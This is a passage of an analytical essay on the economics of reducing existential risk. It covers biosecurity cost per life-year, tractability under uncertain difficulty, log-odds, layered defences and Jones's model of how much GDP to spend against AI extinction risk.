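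They assume that a programme spends $250 billion on biosecurity and cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level. The cost of each year of life saved is *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*), where *C* is the cost of the programme, *N* is the expected number of biological catastrophes per century without it, *L* is the number of life-years that a catastrophe would destroy, and *R* is the relative reduction of 1%. They take *L* to be 10^16, which is ten billion people living on Earth for a million years. They estimate *N* in three ways, which produce very different results.

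Thorstad objects that a million years of survival is very unlikely if total existential risk is high. A biological catastrophe can destroy only the future humanity would otherwise have had, and other dangers may cut that future short. He therefore argues that *N* and *L* have to be modelled together.

In his version, *b* is the biological risk per century, and *r* is the total risk per century from all sources. He assumes for simplicity that a biological catastrophe and another kind never fall in the same century, so the separate risks add up to *r*. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years per century, and under the constant-risk model the future then holds 10^12 × (1 − *r*)/*r* life-years in expectation. If the programme lowers the total risk to *r* − 0.01*b* in every century, it adds

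10^12 × 0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

life-years. Since 0.01*b* is tiny compared with *r*, this is very close to 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r*^2. If the programme lowers the risk in this century only, it adds 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r*.

If biological risk is 2% and total risk is 20%, the programme cuts the total to 19.98%. This saves about five billion life-years at $50 each if the cut is permanent, or one billion at $250 each if it lasts for one century. The table gives Thorstad's results for all three estimates of biological risk, in dollars per life-year.

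| Model | Biological catastrophes per century | Original cost | Total risk of 20%, permanent cut | Total risk of 20%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.125 to 5 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 |

(The $5 in the first row seems to be a slip, because the original formula gives $0.50 for 0.005 catastrophes per century.)

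Apart from rounding, the costs in the last column are 2,000 times what the original formula gives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that survivors last another 10,000 centuries, but at a risk of 20% per century they can expect only five. The permanent cut costs only 400 times as much as in the original, because it keeps preventing catastrophes for as long as humanity lasts, which is also about five centuries. The last column is the closer comparison because the original formula counts only one century's catastrophes, although Thorstad takes the original model to describe a permanent cut.

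Whether the programme still looks worthwhile depends on what else the money could buy. Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best charities in global health. At a total risk of 20%, the programme comes close to that only under Model 1 with a permanent cut. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, and under Model 1 the programme costs much less than that per life-year, even if the cut lasts for a single century.

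The programme is much more cost-effective if the total risk is 1% per century. In Model 3, a cut that lasts for this century then costs $1,800 to $5,000 per life-year, and a permanent cut costs $18 to $50, the same as in the original. The programme would also be more cost-effective if the risk fell after this century. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, the cost in Model 1 by Thorstad's method would be $1.25 to $5 per life-year, even for a cut that lasts only this century.

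Thorstad also doubts that ten billion people will be alive in every future century. He cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 per woman. Thirty billion lives of eighty years each total 2.4 × 10^12 life-years, about 4,000 times fewer than the original model assumes. On that projection, the programme would be expensive even if there were no background risk.

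None of these changes affects the programme's leverage. In Model 1, the programme removes between half a basis point and two basis points of this century's risk, costing $125 billion to $500 billion per basis point. In Model 3, it costs at least $18 trillion per basis point. These costs follow from the assumption that $250 billion buys a 1% cut in a small risk.

### Catastrophes that compete for the same money

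Most cost-benefit studies of global catastrophes look at one danger at a time. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting catastrophes* that this can lead a society to the wrong choice when it faces several, such as bioterrorism, megaviruses and climate change. Even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost of averting it, society should not necessarily avert them all. Programmes to avert catastrophes are large enough to change how rich a society is and how much it still stands to lose, so the value of each programme depends on which others go ahead.

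An example with invented numbers gives the same result. A country has an income of 100 and faces two independent catastrophes, each with a 50% chance of halving its income. Averting either one costs 30. A loss hurts more when people are already poor, so let hardship be 100 divided by income.

| Policy | Possible incomes | Average hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100 (25% chance), 50 (50%), 25 (25%) | 2.25 |
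| Avert one | 70 (50%), 35 (50%) | 2.14 |
| Avert both | 40 (certain) | 2.50 |

Averting either catastrophe alone makes the country better off, but averting both leaves it worse off than doing nothing, because the second payment of 30 comes out of an income of 70 instead of 100. An analyst who assessed each programme separately would approve both. The problem arises because each programme takes a large share of the country's income. An organisation spending $10 million is too small to affect the world's income in this way, so the result matters mainly to governments planning very large programmes.

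The example also shows that background risk can make prevention more valuable. Leaving costs aside, averting one catastrophe lowers average hardship by 0.75 if the other remains and by only 0.5 if it doesn't, because halving people's income hurts them more if it has already been halved. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, found a similar effect for pandemics, estimating that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major ones, partly because of the risk of economic contractions. A background risk of extinction makes prevention less valuable, because extinction would leave nobody to benefit from averting the other catastrophe.

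### Survival and the quality of the future

The value of the future depends on whether humanity survives and on how good the future is if it does. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, approximates the future's expected value as *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids anything this century that would leave the future with almost no value. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

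As an illustration, Forethought sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising flourishing to its maximum would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The most that work on survival could add is small in this example because humanity will probably survive anyway and the future survivors can expect is far from the best one.

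The same arithmetic applies to small improvements. One extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. Closing 1% of the gap between flourishing and its maximum is worth 36 times as much as closing 1% of the gap for survival. Forethought prefers this second comparison and works it out for a range of values it considers reasonable:

| Survival | Flourishing | Flourishing's advantage for one extra percentage point | Flourishing's advantage for closing 1% of the gap |
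|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

The last column follows the rule for independent risks. In the 80% and 10% example, the odds of not surviving are 1 to 4 and the odds for the missing value are 9 to 1, which is 36 times as high. The result depends on both *S* and *F*, and nobody has measured how far a typical surviving civilisation would fall short of the best one.

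It also depends on what counts as existential risk. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A civilisation stuck for ever at 1% of its potential would count as having survived, but it would have suffered an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. So some of the work that Forethought classes as improving the future is also work on existential risk.

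Survival and flourishing may also be correlated. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and flourishing is 19% of the best feasible level; if it is badly run, the risk is 38% and flourishing is 1%. Average flourishing is 10%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because badly run worlds carry most of the risk. The future it saves is therefore worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best feasible one, about a fifth of the overall average. The correlation could also run the other way, and Forethought acknowledges that the question is open.

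### Whether the quality of the future is harder to change

A large gap between the future people can expect and the best possible one is an opportunity only if someone can narrow it. Forethought says that if its case for improving flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. It guesses that improving flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors roughly cancel.

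There are several reasons to expect work on flourishing to be harder than work on survival. A single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics or fund research on making AI safe, but deciding what rights AI systems should have, or who may use the resources of other star systems, requires laws and often international agreement. Most people also want to stay alive, so evidence of danger can persuade them to support work on survival. But few people care how distant resources are used, and some would have selfish reasons to oppose good policies, such as rights for AI systems. Finally, many of these questions will arise only after AI is far more advanced, so early work may be irrelevant. The field may also develop too slowly to inform the important decisions.

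In reply, Forethought mainly cites the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens. A decade earlier, both areas had seemed intractable, with few organisations to fund or join. Research and new organisations changed that, and the same could happen for flourishing. This history is evidence that a neglected field can develop ways to use money and people. It is weaker evidence about tractability, because the growth of a field does not show how much risk the field has removed.

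Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) examines a different reason for doubt. An average chance of 10% could mean that the outcome is still open, or that it is nearly settled and nobody knows which way. A campaigner can influence a council vote more easily if the members are undecided than if they will all follow a mayor who has privately made up his mind, even if the odds look the same from outside.

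In its model, a given amount of effort changes a probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. If *p* is uncertain, the expected effect is proportional to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*, where *m* is the average of *p*. For example, if the chance of flourishing is known to be 10%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09. If instead there is a 90% probability that the chance is 1% and a 10% probability that it is 91%, the average chance is still 10%, but the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.017, so the same effort has less than a fifth of the expected effect.

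On its author's best guess about the uncertainty, the expected effect of work on flourishing falls by about 60%. The effect of work on survival falls less, because people know more about the chance of survival. Work on survival therefore looks about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it did before, which is a small change compared with an advantage of 36 times. But the comparison assumes that effort has equal control over survival and flourishing, so it leaves out the worry that laws and values are harder to change than stockpiles and research budgets.

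Because the model multiplies survival by flourishing, Forethought also recommends choosing between projects that improve survival as if flourishing will turn out well. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely, one with a 1% chance of flourishing and the other with a 19% chance. A project that raises survival by two percentage points only in the first kind prevents twice as many catastrophes as one that raises it by one point only in the second, but it does about a tenth as much good.

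## How the difficulty of a problem affects what extra effort achieves

How far a project reduces a risk depends on how hard the problem is and how much work others will do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), values work in his field by multiplying two quantities. One is the share of humanity's expected future that would be lost through alignment failures, which he put at about 10%. The other is the elasticity of that loss to effort, or tractability. Published estimates of the size of existential risks are common, but estimates of elasticity are rare, and most reasoning about it comes from simple models.

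### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some problems bring benefits only once they are completely solved. Ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth little if nobody finds the last one. In a simple model, such a problem has a difficulty *D*, the total spending needed to solve it, and spending less achieves nothing. A shipbuilder can estimate *D* for a ship to within a factor of two or three, but people may not know even the order of magnitude of *D* for a research question.

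In that situation, Cotton-Barratt argues, the expected benefit of work on the problem grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. The simplest version assumes that *D* lies between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*, and that every doubling of spending within the range is equally likely to reach it. Total spending of *z* then solves the problem with probability

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

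The chance that one more dollar makes the difference is the derivative of this, 1 / [*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)]. It halves each time total spending doubles.

Suppose a technical problem would cost somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion to solve. The range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Suppose also that the existential risk is 20% if nobody solves the problem in time and zero if somebody does. The effect of an extra $10 million depends on how much everyone else will spend.

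| Spending by everyone else | Chance that they solve it | Remaining risk | Chance added by $10 million | Risk removed, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | 15% | 7.5 points | 151 | $66,000 |
| $100 million | 50% | 10% | 1.03 points | 21 | $480,000 |
| $1 billion | 75% | 5% | 0.11 points | 2.2 | $4.6 million |

The remaining risk in the last row is a third of that in the first, but removing a basis point costs seventy times as much. Most of the increase in cost comes from the money others have already put in.

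The first column is everyone else's total spending by the deadline. A donor who gives $10 million to a field that has spent only $10 million appears to double its resources. If the field will spend $1 billion by the deadline anyway, the gift adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success, unless it also attracts other money or makes later work more productive.

Past failure also changes the odds. If a field has spent $100 million without success, *D* must be more than $100 million, and the next $10 million has a 2.1% chance of solving the problem. That is twice the figure in the table, because failure has ruled out half of the original possibilities. But the 2.1% figure assumes that a solution exists. If the problem initially had an 80% chance of being solvable, that chance falls to 67% after the field spends $100 million without success, and the next $10 million has about a 1.4%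 chance of solving it.

The model is meant for problems we know little about, so people who know more about a particular problem should adjust its estimates. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Doubling the spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference.

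### When a best guess misleads

Advocates sometimes overstate the value of extra effort by arguing that the world will fall just short of solving a problem, so that one more push would be enough. In the example above, suppose the best guess for *D* is $105 million. If that guess were exactly right, the $100 million from others would fail and an extra $10 million would succeed, so the donor would remove the whole 20% risk, or 2,000 basis points. Allowing for uncertainty about *D* reduces this to 21 basis points.

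This error grows with the uncertainty about *D*. Suppose total spending rises from $100 million to $110 million, and both amounts fall within the range of possible values. The increase has a 14% chance of making the difference between failure and success if the range spans a factor of two, a 2.1% chance if it spans a factor of 100, and a 0.5% chance if it spans a factor of 100 million. A best guess can also understate the value of extra work. A guess of $500 million would imply that the donation is useless, although it has about a 1% chance of success in the original example.

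Multiplying averages causes a similar error when the size of a risk is related to how hard it is to reduce. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 40% or 2%. If it is 40%, that is because the problem is very hard, and $10 million cuts the risk by only one part in 100,000. If it is 2%, the same money cuts it by one part in 100. The average risk is 21% and the average relative cut is about 0.5%, so multiplying them gives a reduction of 10.5 basis points. The correct average reduction is about one basis point, because the money works well only if the risk is small. The leverage identity holds in each case, but multiplying the averages is correct only if the size of the risk and the relative cut are uncorrelated.

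### Fields with many problems

Work on an existential risk usually involves many problems, some far harder than others. Cotton-Barratt shows why a whole field may also have logarithmic returns. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not consistently more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth much more than the rest.

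For example, suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Solving the first ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings about the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

The result holds even when researchers choose their problems poorly. Cotton-Barratt compares people who always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost with people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Both groups get roughly logarithmic returns over the middle of the range, though marginal returns fall more slowly for the second group. In his example of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the second group's marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared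 with 2 under exactly logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, whose difficulty spans more orders of magnitude, the factor is 1.9.

Some evidence suggests that returns to effort are logarithmic in real fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. American approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises at a constant rate. But other factors, such as growing regulation, could also hold back drug approvals, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that running out of easy discoveries explains the whole trend.

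He expects the pattern to fail early and late in a field's development. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which counted first-rate contributors against all contributors, found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. Under square-root growth, four times the effort brings twice the output, so returns fall more slowly than under logarithmic growth. This might apply to the many young fields concerned with existential risk, although a count of good researchers is a poor measure of progress. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. According to *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, progress has an upper bound if the promise of different lines of inquiry varies over many orders of magnitude and people pursue the best ones first. For example, if each line is half as promising as the one before, all the later ones together add no more than the first did.

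Logarithmic returns also explain Ord's rule that spending on each risk should be proportional to its size. If a risk has size *r* and tractability *T*, and people already spend *z* on it, one more dollar removes about *r* × *T*/*z* of the risk. Moving money from one risk to another helps until this amount is the same for both. If the risks are equally tractable, this happens when *z* is proportional to *r*. The rule describes the best final division of money, so if a large risk already receives more than its share, the next dollar does more good against a smaller one.

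### Risks near 0% and 100%

A probability cannot rise above 100%, so returns must eventually slow down even if a field has no shortage of problems. A common way to represent this is to suppose that effort changes the log-odds of a catastrophe, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to *p* is

1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*) = 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

A small step ε in log-odds therefore changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)ε. This is 0.25ε at a probability of 50%, 0.09ε at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01ε at 1% or 99%. The relative reduction in the risk is (1 − *p*)ε. The next table gives both for a step of 0.01.

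| Existential risk | Absolute reduction, in basis points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.001% |

For risks up to about 10%, the relative reduction hardly changes, so leverage is almost proportional to the size of the risk. All of Ord's estimates for single sources of risk are in this range. Above 50%, further increases in risk lower the leverage, and a risk of 99% offers no more leverage than a risk of 1%. The ceiling is 99 times as high, but the same step removes a much smaller share of the risk.

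The threshold model produces this curve if intermediate values of *D* are more likely than extreme ones. Let *m* be the spending that gives an even chance of success. If the logarithm of *D* follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the odds of success after spending *z* are (*z*/*m*)^*k*, where *k* is larger when people are more certain of the difficulty. Doubling spending multiplies the odds by 2^*k*.

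The formula *p*(1 − *p*) applies to each doubling of effort, and a doubling costs far less in a small field than in a large one. Suppose a problem has an even chance of being solved at $10 billion, and *k* is 1. A field that will spend $10 million has a 0.1% chance of success, and another $10 million adds 0.1 percentage points. A field that will spend $1 billion has a 9.1% chance, and another $10 million adds only 0.08 points. The first field's chance is small mainly because it has little money, so the small chance does not mean that leverage is low.

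With *k* equal to 2, however, the same $10 million adds about 65 times as much in the billion-dollar field as in the tiny one. At that level of certainty, both fields are almost sure to fall short, and the larger one is closer to the amount required. Neglect is therefore a good sign for extra funding when the difficulty is very uncertain, but it can be a bad one when people know the problem needs far more than anyone will spend.

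### Counting progress in log-odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) uses this curve to explain why some projects are not worth rescuing. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the dialogue, an investor wants a security expert to help a company whose leader does not take security seriously, hoping to raise its chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that good advice might multiply the chance by five, but that would only lower the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1.

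That is a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. If a project has a 15% chance of success, multiplying its odds by five would raise the chance to about 47%. The dialogue recommends looking for improvements to projects like the second.

Yudkowsky later applied the same scale to human survival. According to Ladish's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky thinks that humanity is very likely doomed because AI alignment is extremely hard, and that people should try to maximise the log-odds of survival. Yudkowsky described this as helping humanity to die with more dignity. Ladish finds that description demotivating and prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games that means choosing the moves that win if the right cards turn up.

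One advantage of log-odds is that people who disagree about the risk can still agree about progress. Suppose a breakthrough leads an optimist to lower an estimate of existential risk from 20% to 10%, which divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.25. A pessimist who starts at 99% and divides the odds by the same number ends at 97.8%. They agree on how much the breakthrough helped on the logarithmic scale, though the optimist's estimate fell by ten percentage points and the pessimist's by only 1.2. They still disagree about how difficult the rest of the problem is.

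Log-odds are a poor final goal, however, because people should care about the probability of survival itself. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or 1% chance. The second policy is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would reject it. They might also refuse free information about which plans work, because learning it could lower the average log-odds.

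Log-odds are more useful when success needs several improvements. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 100,000, and five projects could each multiply them by ten. Together they would make survival as likely as catastrophe. The first to finish adds 0.009 percentage points and the last adds 41, although each multiplies the odds by the same factor and any of them could have come last. If there is a 1% chance that the other four all succeed and a 99% chance that none do, the first project adds about 0.42 percentage points in expectation, more than 45 times what it adds alone. This calculation uses only ordinary probabilities. Ranking projects by log-odds gives the right priorities only if later improvements are likely enough to make the early ones worthwhile.

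### Weighting scenarios by what effort can change

Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is can divide the possibilities into scenarios. In some, humanity will almost certainly succeed without extra effort, and in others it will almost certainly fail even with it. Extra effort matters most in the scenarios in between, so it might seem reasonable to plan as if one of them were true.

A safer approach is to weight each scenario by its probability and by how much the effort would achieve in that scenario. The figures below are invented and assume a project that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.1 in every scenario.

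| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Existential risk in it | Risk removed if it holds | Contribution to the total, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 1% | 0.1 points | 3 |
| Uncertain outcome | 10% | 50% | 2.5 points | 25 |
| Nearly hopeless | 60% | 99.9% | 0.01 points | 0.6 |

The overall risk, averaged across the scenarios, is about 65%. Applying the *p*(1 − *p*) formula to that average would give a reduction of 227 basis points, but adding up the reductions in each scenario gives only 29. Forethought found the same effect of uncertainty for work on flourishing. Here, the scenario with an uncertain outcome accounts for 87% of the project's value, although it has only a 10% chance of being true.

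The project should be designed mainly for that scenario, but the others still matter. A drastic plan might help when the outcome is uncertain but do harm when the problem is easy. If it lowered the chance of survival in the easy scenario by one percentage point, it would lose 30 basis points, slightly more than the project's entire value in the table.

Planning as if a favourable scenario were certain becomes more dangerous when people do it repeatedly. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, it has a 0.8% chance of applying to the real world. People who add these assumptions one at a time may not notice how low the combined probability has become. They may also have judged a scenario hopeless too soon, so some research into it can be worthwhile even if current methods would achieve nothing in it.

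### The hundredfold range

If returns are logarithmic, most problems may differ less in tractability than people assume. Thomas Kwa measures tractability by the share of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it is expected to solve, and he takes 10% as a typical value.

One doubling of resources would completely solve a problem that was ten times more tractable, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1% of it, so solving a tenth would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He expects that a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving a famous mathematical conjecture. Most problems would then have a tractability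 between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

This makes the size of a risk matter more when sizes differ by more than a factor of 100. On Ord's estimates, the existential risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids and comets. If work on asteroids were 100 times as tractable, and spending on both risks were equal, AI would still offer 1,000 times the leverage. The risk from AI is only 100 times the risk from nuclear war, so the largest difference in tractability that Kwa expects would cancel it. The risks from AI and engineered pandemics differ by a factor of about three, so tractability could easily determine which offers more leverage.

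Differences in spending between fields aren't limited to a factor of a hundred. A field with $1 million in spending is a thousand times as neglected as one with $1 billion, which can outweigh a large difference in the size of the risk. Even the first comparison would be close if the world spent a thousand times as much on AI safety as on asteroids.

Kwa's argument is strongest for problems that people might be able to solve but do not understand well. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being solvable and, if it is solvable, each doubling would solve a tenth of it. The expected tractability is then 1% per doubling, which is still within the range. Someone who places the problem far below the range must be very confident that it is impossible, or that the next doubling will achieve unusually little. Such confidence is sometimes justified. Physicists do not work on antigravity or time travel,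 because they have no way to approach either problem and extra money would not provide one.

On a logistic curve, a problem can be nearly hopeless for now without being impossible. Suppose the odds of success are one in a million, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and each doubling of effort multiplies them by five. The next doubling would lower the chance of failure by only 0.0004 percentage points, 25,000 times less than Kwa's typical 10%. Yet ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, would raise the chance of success to about 91%. The pessimist and Kwa could therefore both be right about what a thousand times the resources would do, while the next $10 million would still achieve very little. The hundredfold range requires each doubling to achieve about as much as the others, which someone with Yudkowsky's view denies.

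The tractability of a nearly solved problem depends on how people define the problem. Suppose earlier work has removed 99% of a risk, and the next doubling of effort would remove half of what remains. The tractability is 0.5% measured against the original risk and 50% measured against the remaining risk. The absolute reduction is the same, so either figure is correct if size and tractability use the same definition. Combining the original size with the 50% figure would overstate the project's leverage a hundredfold. Problems with a known method and a predictable cost can fall above the range. The search for large asteroids, for example, was unusually tractable.

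### Several layers of defence

Many catastrophes happen only if several things go wrong in turn. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover. For an engineered pandemic, these might include controls on dangerous research, rapid detection of outbreaks, and shelters that are self-sufficient for years. The model covers only human extinction, not other existential catastrophes.

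If *c* is the probability that prevention fails, *g* the probability that response then fails, and *e* the probability that resilience fails after that, the risk of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any of these probabilities halves the risk, but a cut of five percentage points reduces the risk more when the probability is smaller. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, which gives a risk of 1%. Lowering *g* by five points reduces the risk to 0.9%, while the same cut reduces it to 0.75% for *c* and 0.5% for *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve most easily.

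A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, its effects will almost certainly be global, and little can be done after the impact to prevent that. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or on producing food after an impact. The logistic curve supports the same conclusion, since a small reduction of ε in log-odds lowers a 99% chance of failure by a fraction of only 0.01ε, but lowers a 10% chance by a fraction of 0.9ε.

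Once the cheapest improvements to one layer have been made, another layer becomes the better investment, so a large budget should usually cover all three. A small budget may run out before that happens. A government planning its whole defence against pandemics has reason to fund every layer, while an organisation with $10 million may do best to concentrate on one.

Defences that work in sequence also make each other less valuable, as happens with disasters that threaten extinction only in combination. In the example with a 1% risk, halving one of the three probabilities removes 50 basis points, halving a second removes 25, and halving the third removes 12.5, for a total of 87.5.

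The layers may fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that bad global governance and regional wars weaken many defences at once. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly governed, and each layer has a 10% chance of failure in a well-governed world and a 90% chance in a badly governed one. Each layer then has an average failure chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages for all three gives a risk of 12.5%. The true figure is 36.5%, because nearly all the danger comes from badly governed worlds, where the risk is 73%. In those worlds, cutting one layer's chance of failure from 90% to 80% lowers the risk to 65%. A reform that did the same for all three layers would lower it to 51%.

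## Cost-benefit models of spending on large and small risks

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they set standards for roads or clean air. Economists have also applied it to existential risk. Leverage measures how much risk a dollar removes, and cost-benefit analysis adds an estimate of how much that reduction is worth. Most of the calculations below count only or mainly people alive today, so the dispute about risk in later centuries hardly affects their results.

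### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to small changes in risk spread over many people, and is not the amount a person would accept in return for certain death.

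Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

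One basis point of extinction risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for everyone. At $10 million per life, removing it is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the whole country. A government that cared only about its living citizens should pay up to that amount per basis point.

### Jones's model of the best amount to spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025) used this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to work out what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He begins with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

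In his model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on safety. After a period of ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), and otherwise they live out the rest of their lives, which are worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption, so *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this can be rearranged as

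*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

The first factor, η, is the elasticity of the risk to spending, or its tractability. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 for a life worth $10 million and annual consumption of $56,000. As a rough illustration, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the best share of GDP to spend is just under 1.8%.

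To go further, he needs to know how the risk responds to each level of spending. He assumes the curve

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × *e*^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, *N* is the number of people paying, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Jones sets α by choosing ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, δ0 is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount could bring it below 0.5%.

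The table gives results from the March 2025 version of the paper. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others at the baseline.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove four fifths of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
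| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A larger risk justifies more spending, though less than proportionally, because each further sacrifice of income hurts more and removes less risk. In this model, the size of the risk, δ0, matters only when multiplied by φ, the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. The product, φδ0, is the most that spending can reduce the risk. A 2% risk of which money can remove a tenth justifies spending 5.9% of GDP, less than the 8.3% justified by a 0.5% risk of which money can remove half.

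Jones also chose a curve on which a given sum removes the same fraction of a large risk as of a small one. Leverage is proportional to the size of the risk only because of this assumption.

### When the best amount is nothing

If even the first dollar does more good as consumption, the best amount to spend on safety is zero. The slope of the risk curve at zero spending is −α*N*φδ0. In Jones's units, *u*′(*y*) is 1 and α*N* is roughly ξ*T*, where *T* is the length of the period in years. Spending nothing is therefore best when

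ξ*T* × (φδ0 × β*V*) < 1

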